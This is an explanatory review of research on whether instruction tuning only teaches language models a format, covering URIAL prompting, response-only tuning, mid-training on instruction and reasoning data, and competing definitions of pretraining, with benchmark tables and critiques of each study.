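In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried URIAL on more base models, including GPT-4's, which OpenAI let them use. They tested the models on MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each reply from 1 to 10. There is no public information on what instruction data these base models had seen.

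| Base model | First turn: URIAL | First turn: official tuned version | Second turn: URIAL | Second turn: official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

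URIAL won on the first turn for only two models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It lost on every second turn, usually by more. Part of that deficit comes from the prompt, whose examples all stop after one exchange. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three new two-turn examples to the original ones raised it to 6.71, which still left a gap of a full point. LIMA had improved in the same way after training on 30 dialogues.

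First-turn scores rose with more examples but levelled off after 10 to 30, although the context window could hold many more. Choosing examples by their effect on the score worked better than simply adding more. With three added examples chosen this way, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 on the first turn, compared with 8.27 for its tuned version.

Official tuned models have seen far more data than fits in a prompt, so Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on equal numbers of examples. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods gave almost the same first-turn scores up to about 50 examples, after which fine-tuning pulled ahead. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match its best result. Fine-tuning was clearly better on the second turn, even though its training examples had only one turn. A handful of examples therefore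 seems to teach a model much the same thing through prompting as through fine-tuning. Large datasets add something that prompts didn't reproduce, but these scores can't determine whether it is a more reliable format or new skill.

Some of URIAL's apparent success came from Lin and colleagues' decoding settings, which were greedy decoding with a penalty on repeated tokens. With those settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. At higher sampling temperatures the unprompted model did much worse, while the tuned model's scores barely changed. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding about the branching factor, since random sampling hurts a model more when it spreads its probability widely.

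### Tuning without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to follow instructions without being trained on any. They deleted the prompts from LIMA's training set and fine-tuned base models on the answers alone. A judge then compared each model with the same base model tuned on the complete examples, so a win rate of 50 percent would mean equal quality. Llama-2-7B won 43.3 percent of comparisons after training on answers alone, up from 2.4 percent with no tuning. OLMo-7B-Feb2024 won 43.7 percent, up from 4.7 percent. OLMo is the cleaner test because its developers hadn't intentionally put instruction-tuning data in its pretraining corpus.

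Training on answers alone can't teach a model which answer belongs to which question, but the base models could apparently match them already. Given an instruction, untuned Llama-2-7B assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to the answer to some other instruction 80.4 percent of the time. After ordinary instruction tuning, the figure was 77.4 percent. The untuned model's problem was that it assigned a higher probability to other kinds of text, such as a further list of questions, than to any answer.

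Zhao and colleagues saw something similar with prompts. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.94 when they showed it URIAL's three answers without the questions, almost as good as with the full prompt. The score fell to 5.04 when they paired the answers with the wrong questions.

The training answers don't even have to resemble the answers a user would want. Hewitt and colleagues trained models on a single narrow task and then gave them general requests. Llama-2-7B won 23.7 percent of comparisons after training on grade-school mathematics and 22.9 percent after training on poems. It mostly didn't answer in equations or verse. Models trained on records of chess games were the exception, and replied to almost everything with a list of moves.

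Finally, the researchers left the weights alone and wrote three rules by hand. The rules make the end of the answer more likely as it gets longer, raise or lower the probabilities of 15 fixed tokens, and penalise tokens already used. At each step, the method multiplies the base model's probability for every token by the probability the rules give it, then rescales the products to sum to one:

*p*(token) = *p*_base(token) × *p*_rules(token) / *Z*

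With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4 percent of comparisons. Dropping any one rule cut this to between 10 and 16 percent. The experiment partly answers the chess objection, because the change needed for basic instruction following is simple as well as sparse. The rules contain no information about Broadway actors, state names or kickball, yet the model wrote a coherent answer about each. Only the kickball answer was really good.

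However, all these comparisons were against a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about 1,000 examples. A 24 percent win rate against that model is a modest standard of helpfulness and, like LIMA's results, is not evidence about harder skills such as programming. The three rules, like URIAL's prompt, also suggest measuring superficiality by the length of the program that adapts a model, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues later did.

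### Whether tuned models solve new tasks

If tuning only makes existing abilities easier to use, a tuned model should be able to do the same tasks that its base can do with examples in the prompt. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested this by instruction-tuning 90 models built on Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B. The training data came from 37 conventional language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. The tuned models' performance across tasks correlated significantly with that of the prompted bases. On BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks chosen to be difficult for language models, the tuned models solved none that their bases couldn't also solve with examples.

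The correlation is limited evidence because it doesn't measure how much tuning improved the scores. If a base model scored 20, 40 and 60 percent on three tasks and tuning raised these to 50, 70 and 90, the rank correlation would be perfect despite the large gains. The result about solvable tasks is more relevant to the hypothesis, but it comes from only six BIG-Bench tasks. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also acknowledge that the base models might have seen some of the test tasks in pretraining. Their tuning data contained mostly short language exercises, so the study can't rule out that other post-training, such as training on long worked solutions or reinforcement learning, would add new abilities.

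### How tuning changes the range of answers

The LIMA paper's phrase "subdistribution of formats" suggests that a tuned model gives some of the answers its base would have given. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, studied what happens to the other answers. They sampled five answers to each of 434 questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended questions from LIMA's data, using Llama-2-7B and its chat version.

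The chat model's answers resembled each other much more than the base model's did. On the disputed questions, pairs of answers from the base model shared an average of 17 percent of their distinct word stems, compared with 36 percent for the chat model. But the chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long and covered more points. The base model usually argued for yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides. When a base answer contained something the chat answer left out, GPT-4 tended to rate the base answer as unhelpful.

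Lake and colleagues take their title's terms from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A model has distributional pluralism if the spread of its answers matches the spread of views in some population, and Overton pluralism if it gives the whole range of reasonable answers. They conclude that tuning reduces the variety between answers and increases the variety within each one. Format in this sense includes more than greetings and bullet points, because replacing a plain "yes" with an account of both sides changes what the model asserts, even if every fact in the account came from pretraining.

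Lake and colleagues then tried to get the chat model's answers out of the base model by prompting. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five base-model answers shared 33 percent of its word stems with a chat answer, almost matching the 34 percent average between two chat answers. In a similar test, prompting also brought the base version of Mistral-7B close to its tuned version. They take these results as further support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. But their most successful prompts included GPT-4's summary of the chat answer that the base model was supposed to reproduce. The base model could evidently write such an answer from an outline, but the outline's content came from the chat model.

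## Pretraining: what a base model has learned once instruction and reasoning data are mixed in

Some recent base models almost never follow a question with more questions, though a model that has learned only to continue web pages should sometimes do so. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response tried to answer the question, correctly or not, or just continued the text.

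The Qwen2.5 models answered 100 percent of the questions when given no template. Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and DeepSeek-V3-Base answered less often, and improved when a template presented the question as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest rate without a template, so Liu and colleagues call it a "nearly pure base model". This fits Mo and colleagues' table of mid-training data, which lists no instruction data for DeepSeek-V3.

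### What a template does to Qwen2.5

Liu and colleagues also tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics benchmarks, changing only the prompt. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four solved examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
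| Template used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 7.9 | 0.0 |

The 7-billion-parameter model can do mathematics despite the zero in the last row. The DeepSeek template asks for reasoning and an answer in separate tags, and with it the model almost never produced a correct answer that the grader could find. If a developer began reinforcement learning with this template, the score would start at zero, and much of the later improvement would only restore what the model could already do when given the question alone.

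In the third row, adding solved examples to the prompt lowered the larger model's score by 14 points, even though such examples usually help a base model, as they did in Lin and colleagues' experiments with URIAL. The larger model had apparently already learned to answer a bare question by writing a solution.

The explanation for these scores and answering rates is partly a guess. Liu and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math's developers used question-answer pairs from a chat model's data in pretraining. They suspect that the developers joined each question directly to its answer and trained the model to predict both, which would make the base model "SFT-like" before any post-training. Liu and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to the training data.

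The models' better performance without chat markers supports the guess. A simpler explanation is that mathematics training data includes many textbooks in which solutions follow problems, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-Math-7B also specialises in mathematics and still answered more often with a template than without one. This reasoning assumes that the two mathematics corpora don't differ in some other relevant way.

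Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) similarly write in *SimpleRL-Zoo* that base models across the Qwen2.5 family already follow instructions and reflect on their work because of the "extensive use of synthetic data during pretraining". They didn't test this explanation, but they had GPT-4o label models' solutions to olympiad problems for habits such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B had these habits from the start, and reinforcement learning changed them little. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking appeared in almost no solutions before reinforcement learning and in about half afterward.

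Self-correction is not a reliable sign of instruction data. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the least assistant-like model in Liu and colleagues' test, also wrote phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" when given DeepSeek's template. It could have learned them from people working through problems online, or from chatbot transcripts already on the web.

Tencent is more direct about what went into its base model. *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025), the report on its 560-billion-parameter model, describes pretraining on 16 trillion tokens, followed by a 300-billion-token annealing phase that included code, mathematics, synthetic data and instruction data with long chains of reasoning. Tencent moved a "substantial portion" of its instruction data into this phase, and reports that this reduced the amount of SFT the model needed and left more room for improvement in reinforcement learning. The report does not compare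 the model with one trained without this change, and Tencent still used three million instructions for SFT.

The Tencent team also had to prevent the base model from writing test questions when it was supposed to continue ordinary text. They kept some web pages in the mixture and restricted which parts of the question-answer data counted towards the loss. The usual concern is the opposite, that a base model will treat a question as ordinary text.

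### PRISM: adding mid-training to finished base models

Qwen and DeepSeek differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of mid-training. In *PRISM*, an IBM study presented at ICML, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained the same base models with and without an added mid-training phase. The seven models had 3 to 24 billion parameters and came from the Granite, Llama, Mistral and Nemotron-H families. The researchers didn't know the composition of the original pretraining corpora, so they couldn't rule out that some of the models had already been trained on instructions.

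The added phase used about 27 billion tokens. It combined general web pages, code and mathematical web text with worked solutions in mathematics, programming and science, and a small amount of chat data. In the reasoning and chat data, the researchers put each answer after its question, with only a line break between them. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers used much the same format.

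To see what changed, Runwal and colleagues gave three of the models 200 problems from MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and sampled eight answers to each problem. All the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Stage | Correct | Median answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-8B | Original base model | 16.9% | 120 |
| | After mid-training | 75.5% | 2,254 |
| | After reinforcement learning | 79.5% | 1,700 |
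| Llama-3.1-8B | Original base model | 2.6% | 158 |
| | After mid-training | 43.1% | 1,052 |
| | After reinforcement learning | 64.6% | 1,188 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | Original base model | 66.6% | 452 |
| | After mid-training | 61.6% | 1,928 |
| | After reinforcement learning | 83.0% | 1,780 |

Granite's accuracy rose by 59 points before any post-training, while its answers became almost 19 times as long. Co-author Ashish Agrawal told IBM Research that mid-training "teaches models to reason, not just answer". Nemotron-H's results make that conclusion less certain, because its answers also became much longer but slightly less accurate. Mid-training evidently gave all three models a new way of writing solutions, which immediately helped only when the model had been doing badly before.

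Other tests suggest that these prompts understated what Granite could already do. On GSM8K, which the Open LLM Leaderboard tests with solved examples in the prompt, the original model scored 56.3 percent, and mid-training on the full mixture raised this to 74.2. That gain of 18 points is much smaller than the earlier 59, though the two aren't directly comparable because GSM8K's problems are easier. Nemotron-H's base score also depended on the test conditions, at 49.5 percent on MATH500 in the study's main comparison and 66.6 percent on the 200-problem subset. A fairer baseline would have given the original models a few long worked solutions in the prompt, but the study doesn't include one.

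Still, a better prompt is unlikely to explain all of the gains. On the 2024 AIME, a much harder competition, Granite went from 0.5 to 37.2 percent, and Mistral-7B from 0 to 28.9. The content of the data also mattered. Mid-training Granite on mathematics alone barely changed its average score on programming benchmarks, from 2.1 to 2.8, but adding code data raised it to 10.7. If the training had only taught the model to write longer answers, the subject of the data should have mattered less.

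Adding science data to the mathematics and code mixture during mid-training raised Granite's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, from 19.0 to 29.1 percent. This gain is hard to interpret because the lower score is below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. But the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, after which the version with science data scored 52.9 percent and the version without it scored 35.5. Adding science problems to the reinforcement learning instead made almost no difference, giving 35.7 percent.

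Some abilities declined as others improved. Granite's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by about five points, although its overall leaderboard average held steady. Mid-training on passages of 8,000 tokens also badly damaged its ability to use long documents. On a retrieval test at 128,000 tokens, the score of a version mid-trained on mathematics and code fell from 59.1 to 6.5. Averaging that version's weights with the original's and then training briefly on long documents raised the score to 42.2.

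### Reinforcement learning with and without mid-training

Runwal and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to four of the base models without mid-training them first. Granite ended about 37 points below its mid-trained version in mathematics, 14 below in programming and 5 below in science. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B improved somewhat on MATH500 but stayed near zero on the AIME. Nemotron-H made moderate progress, which the researchers think may reflect more mathematics in its original pretraining.

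The choice of training problems favoured the mid-trained models. The researchers used their mid-trained Granite model to select mathematics problems, keeping those it solved exactly once in 16 attempts. Most of these problems were probably too hard for the original base models. In this kind of training, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, because there is no success to reinforce. The researchers acknowledge that choosing problems separately for each model would probably have worked better.

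Zeng and colleagues provide a partial check, since they matched problem difficulty to each base model. Their training raised Llama-3.1-8B from 39.7 to 79.2 percent on GSM8K and from 13.6 to 23.0 percent on MATH500, but its average score on the 2024 AIME stayed at 0.2 percent. In the IBM study, the same base model reached about 20 percent with mid-training and reinforcement learning, so the choice of problems can't explain the whole difference. But Mistral-Small-24B rose from 0.5 to 13.1 percent on the AIME in Zeng and colleagues' experiment without any added mid-training. IBM's mid-training made reinforcement learning far more effective for these smaller models, but not every base model needs it.

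Mid-training also changed the models' weights far more than reinforcement learning did. In Granite, mid-training changed about 91 percent of the weights by at least one percent of their value, compared with about 4 percent for reinforcement learning. The distance the weights moved, relative to their size, was about 580 times larger in mid-training. Reinforcement learning made changes of similar size whether or not mid-training had come first, but the results were very different. Runwal and colleagues suggest that mid-training moves the weights to a region where small adjustments are useful, but say they haven't established the cause.

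### Which data help, and when

The IBM study couldn't control what its base models had learned earlier. *Midtraining Bridges*, by Liu, Neubig and Xiong, avoided this problem by training models from scratch. They used the Pythia architecture, with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and trained every model on 128 billion tokens. The control used only C4, a collection of filtered web pages. Other versions switched partway to a mixture of C4 and one kind of specialised data. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a small dataset and measured its loss on held-out examples.

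For the 1-billion-parameter model, a mixture with 20 percent code reduced the loss on Python examples from 2.174 to 1.888, which means the model gave each correct token about 33 percent more probability on average (e^0.286 ≈ 1.33). A mixture with 12 percent mathematics reduced the loss on GSM8K solutions from 0.942 to 0.851, or about 10 percent more probability per token. Data from one field did little to reduce the loss on the other.

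Instruction data had almost no effect on the loss. The researchers tried a mixture with 5 percent FLAN, a collection of language tasks phrased as instructions, and the loss changed by at most 0.002 on any of the four fine-tuning datasets. On LIMA's own data, one of the four, it stayed at 3.316.

Liu, Neubig and Xiong explain these results by the distance between datasets. They compare how often each token appears in two datasets, then check whether the mid-training data are closer to the fine-tuning data than C4 is. The closer the mid-training data are relative to C4, the more they tend to help, with a correlation of 0.87 for the smallest models. This would explain the result for LIMA, whose examples came mostly from websites and so are already close to what a model trained on web pages has seen. Programming languages and mathematical notation are much further from ordinary web text.

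The timing of code data mattered at least as much as its quantity. In experiments with the two smallest models, the researchers introduced code at different points, from about 12 billion to 105 billion tokens into the run, and varied its share from 10 to 80 percent. An 80 percent share gave the lowest loss on code when it began early, but did substantially worse than a 10 percent share when it began at 105 billion tokens.

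Raising the share of code didn't make up for introducing it late either. Each run used 128 billion tokens. Results were best with 10 percent code starting at 42 billion tokens, worse with 20 percent starting at 63 billion, and worst with 30 percent starting at 84 billion, even though the later starts meant training on more code (about 13 and 13.2 billion tokens, against 8.6 billion for the earliest). The researchers suggest that a model becomes less able to adapt as pretraining goes on. The learning rate was also falling throughout, which may be much of the reason, since it gave later data less influence on the weights.

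The IBM researchers found the opposite when they tried their mixture at three points in the training of a 3-billion-parameter Granite model. The latest starting point, after the developers had extended the model to long documents, gave 77.4 percent on MATH500, compared with 65.9 and 61.7 for the earlier two. They warn that the later checkpoint may already have been a stronger model. The two teams also asked different questions. Liu, Neubig and Xiong kept the length of the whole run fixed, so starting earlier meant more training on code, while the IBM team added the same phase to checkpoints that had received different amounts of pretraining. Neither result settles when to start such a phase in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

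### Instruction data in larger amounts

Unlike the FLAN result, Kodama and Oda (2026), in *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*, found that instructions had large effects before post-training when they used much more instruction data, covering more subjects. They assembled about 130 million instructions with responses in English and Japanese, totaling more than 90 billion tokens, and divided them into coding, mathematics, reasoning and general requests.

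The researchers started from four base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Two of these, llm-jp-3-1.8b and a model they trained themselves, had no deliberate instruction phase, though their pretraining data may have contained some instructions. Nobody outside the companies that made Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B knows whether those models had such a phase. The researchers trained each of the four models on 25 different mixtures, 100 runs in all, and then gave every resulting model the same SFT on about a million examples.

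The MT-Bench grades given by GPT-4o rose with the share of instruction data, most steeply between 0 and 20 percent, and levelled off at around 80 percent. The next table shows how much of the improvement was already there before SFT. It compares models trained in this phase on ordinary text alone with models whose instruction data were evenly divided among the four categories. The scores before SFT are calculated from the final scores and percentage gains that Kodama and Oda report.

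| English test | Ordinary text: before SFT | Ordinary text: after SFT | Instruction data: before SFT | Instruction data: after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench coding (1–10) | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| MT-Bench mathematics (1–10) | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| MT-Bench reasoning (1–10) | 1.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1% | 13% | 27% | 29% |
| GSM8K | 3% | 8% | 37% | 37% |

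On four of the five tests, the models pretrained with instruction data scored higher before SFT than the models pretrained on ordinary text did after it. SFT on a million examples more than doubled the MT-Bench scores of the ordinary-text models but produced much smaller gains in the others. The pattern is clearest on GSM8K, where it is also least surprising because the instruction data included the benchmark's training problems.

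Kodama and Oda conclude that a model's coding ability is mostly settled before SFT, while mathematics and reasoning continue to improve. The difference is modest: in the balanced mixture, SFT raised the MT-Bench coding score by 17 percent, mathematics by 24 and reasoning by 26. Leaving out a category also hurt the final model. Without mathematics instructions, the GSM8K score after SFT was 24 percent instead of 37. They infer that SFT can't fully compensate for the missing data, but their SFT set contained only about 11 million tokens of English mathematics responses, compared with roughly 13 billion tokens in the instruction corpus. This imbalance makes the result weak evidence about what a larger SFT dataset could do.

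The apparent conflict with Liu, Neubig and Xiong comes mostly from what each study calls instruction data. Liu, Neubig and Xiong used a mixture with 5 percent FLAN, a set of short language exercises, and measured loss. Kodama and Oda used a larger corpus that included worked mathematics and code, and measured whether models gave good answers. These measures can differ because a base model can already predict the words of a chat response fairly well, as Hewitt and colleagues found, and still fail to produce one when asked.

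### Whether later fine-tuning can catch up

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) tried giving more data to a model that started training on reasoning data late. They trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One used only a general corpus of web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, question-answer data with worked reasoning made up 20 percent of the tokens throughout pretraining. One of these three drew that data from a large, varied collection of uneven quality, another from a smaller set of long solutions by strong models, and the third from both.

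The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on the smaller, high-quality set. The two columns in the table below show averages over different tests, and the tests used after SFT are harder, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 26.6 or 29.9 |
| None, with twice as much SFT | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
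| Large, varied collection | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The paper gives both figures in the first row for what appears to be the same setting. With either figure, doubling the SFT data helped, but the model still did worse than every model that had started with reasoning data. Akter and colleagues say this proves that SFT can't make up for a weak foundation.

The paper shows only that doubling the SFT data wasn't enough for the control to catch up. With doubled SFT, the control came close to the model trained on the small high-quality set in mathematics (48.1 against 50.5) and scored slightly higher in science (40.7 against 40.0). Most of the remaining gap was in programming, where the control scored 14.6 against 24.8. The other models had also trained on about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data before SFT began, and the paper doesn't show that doubling the SFT data supplied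 a comparable amount.

The advantage of the large, varied collection is much harder to dismiss. The model trained on it led by almost 13 points even after the other model had received twice as much SFT. A gap also persisted through reinforcement learning between the model trained on both datasets and the one trained on neither. The first averaged 56.7 and the second 37.9. They scored 45.2 and 12.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, and 72.9 and 41.1 percent on MMLU. Because MMLU is a test of knowledge, a gap that large may partly mean that the weaker model was bad at giving answers in the expected form.

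The study suggests that a base model's benchmark scores can miss benefits of its pretraining data. Adding the high-quality set to the large collection did not change the average score before SFT, but after SFT the model trained with the added set scored 4 points higher. Akter and colleagues describe this as a latent benefit that SFT reveals. However, they also used the added data for SFT, so the better model may simply have had more practice on the same examples.

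### Two policies for building a base model

In *The Base Model is Dead*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Singh (2026) argued that developers now want something different from pretraining. Varun Singh leads pretraining at Arcee AI, which builds open-weight models. He qualified his title with "but not really", since every developer still trains a base model. In his account, developers no longer expect that model to mirror the text of the internet and leave post-training to make that knowledge available in a chat. Reinforcement learning now takes up far more of the computing budget, and developers choose pretraining data partly to prepare for it.

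Singh contrasts NVIDIA's and Microsoft's choices of pretraining data. NVIDIA's published pretraining mixture for Nemotron 3 Ultra has three categories labeled "SFT", which contain the kind of questions and answers that developers once kept for post-training. Microsoft took the opposite approach with MAI-Thinking-1. It excluded synthetic data and tried to filter other models' outputs from the web pages it trained on.

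Even under the second policy, which excludes all synthetic conversations, the training data can be far from a sample of the web. Singh puts web text at 15 percent of MAI-Thinking-1's training data, compared with about 85 percent for GPT-3, with code and scientific material taking much of its place. The exact drop is uncertain because the two developers may have defined web text differently.

Singh prefers the first policy, though he says the research hasn't settled the matter. One of his reasons applies only to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. If conversations first appear in post-training, the model may send too many of their tokens to the same subnetworks. Including conversations from the beginning lets it learn a more stable way to distribute tokens.

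Singh also suggests replacing the usual phase names with two categories, learning from supplied text and learning by reinforcement. This groups SFT with pretraining, whereas the superficial alignment hypothesis separates them. His division describes current practice better in one respect, because the same conversation can now appear in any phase before reinforcement learning. But it doesn't account for when training on a kind of data begins, which changed the data's effects in the NVIDIA and *Midtraining Bridges* experiments.

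## Whether the hypothesis becomes trivially true

If developers can train a base model on conversations and worked solutions, a critic can argue that the superficial alignment hypothesis no longer rules anything out:

1. Pretraining means all training before post-training.
2. A developer can put any data into that training.
3. Whatever a model learns from those data, it has learned in pretraining.
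4. A developer can therefore make the hypothesis true of any ability by moving the relevant data to an earlier phase.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a stage-1 checkpoint on two million instruction examples and gets an assistant that scores 80 on some test. Fine-tuning on only 1,000 of those examples gives a score of 50. The hypothesis seems false of this model, since post-training needed a lot of data and supplied much of the skill. The developer goes back to the stage-1 checkpoint, mixes the two million examples into a final training stage before SFT, and fine-tunes the new base model on 1,000 examples. If this assistant also scores 80, the hypothesis seems true of the new base model, although the developer has used the same data to make an equally good assistant.

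Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese video company Bilibili measured the effect of instruction data at this point in training (*Index SLM Technical Report*). They took a checkpoint of a 1.9-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text, and trained two copies for another 50,000 steps while lowering the learning rate. Both copies got natural text with extra books, papers and encyclopedias, but instructions made up 7 percent of the data for one of them.

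| Test | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.8 | 51.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 42.8 | 59.6 |
| GSM8K | 12.8 | 28.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.2 | 18.3 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 63.2 | 57.8 |

Neither copy had any post-training, so by the critic's definition the extra 16 points on GSM8K came from pretraining. Li and colleagues also released full versions of the model with and without instruction data, which averaged 64.9 and 50.6 on six tests. The much larger Llama-2-13B averaged 57.5, so the instruction data was enough to move the small model from below it to above it. About 3 of the 14 points come from HellaSwag. Adding instruction data raised that score in the released models but lowered it in the controlled comparison, so the released model and the comparison may have used different instruction data.

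### Three meanings of "pretraining"

The critic defines pretraining by its position in the sequence of phases. The LIMA paper described it more narrowly as "unsupervised pretraining from raw text", which also specifies an objective (unsupervised) and a kind of data (raw text). For LLaMA, all three criteria covered the same 1.4 trillion tokens, so there was no need to choose between them. For a mid-trained base model, they cover different sets of tokens, and the hypothesis makes a different prediction under each.

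| Pretraining defined by | What the hypothesis predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Position: everything before post-training | Post-training adds little to a given base model except a format | Post-training adds knowledge or skill that neither a prompt nor a small dataset can bring out of that base model |
| Objective: next-token prediction | Preference tuning and reinforcement learning add little except a format | Rewards or preferences give a model knowledge or skill that it didn't get from predicting text |
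| Kind of data: text not written to demonstrate an assistant | Instruction data add little except a format, whichever phase they appear in | Instruction data, in any phase, add knowledge or skill that the other text didn't supply |

The training objective is the least useful of these criteria. SFT also uses next-token prediction, so by this criterion LIMA's 1,000 examples would count as pretraining, and the hypothesis would not apply to the method that Zhou and colleagues tested. Leaving some tokens out of the loss doesn't distinguish SFT either, since Nemotron 3.5 Super's developers also did this in mid-training.

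Defining pretraining by the kind of data avoids the triviality argument, because moving an instruction example to another training stage does not change what kind of data it is. In the thought experiment, both assistants would count against the hypothesis, since each learned from two million demonstrations.

Li and colleagues' results would then count against the hypothesis too, though some of the gains may be less substantial than they look. For ARC, the team scored each model with two methods and reported the higher score. One method checks whether the model gives a high probability to the letter of the right option, so a model could improve just by learning how multiple-choice questions work. The gain on GSM8K is harder to explain this way, because the model has to write out a number.

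This definition is hard to apply because text can resemble an assistant's answers to any degree. Forum answers, cleaned-up forum answers and textbook solutions all fall somewhere between a random web page, which is clearly raw text, and a synthetic conversation, which clearly isn't. Most of LIMA's training text came from community sites, where people were writing for other people, and LLaMA may have already seen some of the same answers in pretraining.

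Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, provide an extreme case by training models from scratch on only instructions and answers. They made about 18 million templates from questions people had typed, then used small language models to match the templates to web documents, fill in the templates and extract answers. At least 80 percent of the text in each answer had to come directly from the document. The resulting models gave better free-form responses than models trained on the same number of tokens from the original documents.

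All of this training counts as pretraining if pretraining is defined by when it happens. If it is defined by kind of data, none of the training counts when the test is question-and-answer form, but most of it does when the test is who wrote the words. The case fits the hypothesis's claim about knowledge quite well, since the facts came from ordinary web pages and the templates supplied the form. It also shows that knowledge and form can come from the same phase. Patel and colleagues partly attribute the usual separation of the two to the small size and narrow range of instruction datasets, which would make it a result of the data available so far.

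Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, a paper on how researchers evaluate base models, distinguish post-training data from pretraining data by what developers leave out. They accept that pretraining data can contain instructions with correct answers, but those data also contain wrong answers, some of them useful. In OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, they found a deliberately mistaken solution to a Bayesian inference problem, included as a warning to students. Post-training data are supposed to contain only successful responses, and a chat template indicates that such a response should follow.

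This works reasonably well for models trained mostly on the web, but it would reclassify some mid-training as post-training. EngGPT2's developers, for example, filled the mid-training phase entirely with worked reasoning in a chat template.

### What changes when developers move data

The thought experiment assumed the two assistants would be equally good. If they aren't, moving data between phases does more than relabel it, because the phase in which a model sees an example affects what it learns.

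*MiniCPM* (2024) reports an experiment close to the imaginary one. The developers took a 1.2-billion-parameter model at the end of its main pretraining phase, before they had deliberately introduced any SFT data, and trained three versions from it. Two finished pretraining on general text and then received different amounts of SFT. The third finished pretraining on general text mixed with SFT data and other high-quality text.

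| End of pretraining | SFT tokens | C-Eval (Chinese exams) | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 6 billion | 40.9 | 47.9 | 34.2 | 7.9 | 30.5 |
| General text | 12 billion | 41.2 | 47.9 | 34.4 | 7.3 | 29.8 |
| SFT data and other high-quality text added | 6 billion | 49.1 | 49.6 | 31.8 | 10.5 | 32.8 |

Doubling the SFT data barely changed the scores, whereas adding such data earlier in training improved every score here except GSM8K. The added high-quality text may explain some of the improvement, particularly on the Chinese exams. The developers found that they still needed a separate SFT phase of about 6 billion tokens, so moving instruction data earlier did not bring them anywhere near the point where 1,000 examples would be enough.

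Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, kept the data fixed and varied only the training schedule. They trained 150-million-parameter models from scratch on 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million came from a target dataset and the rest from web pages in C4. One of the target datasets was the FLAN instruction data. Standard fine-tuning puts all the FLAN data at the end of training and starts a new learning-rate schedule for it.

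Each improvement was measured by how much more FLAN data the less efficient method would have needed to reach the same loss. Using a single learning-rate schedule for the whole run, as in mid-training, was equivalent to having 2.77 times as much data. Moving some of the FLAN data earlier and mixing web pages into the final stage multiplied this by a further 4.80. With all these changes, the same 4 million tokens were as effective as about 13 times as many in standard fine-tuning.

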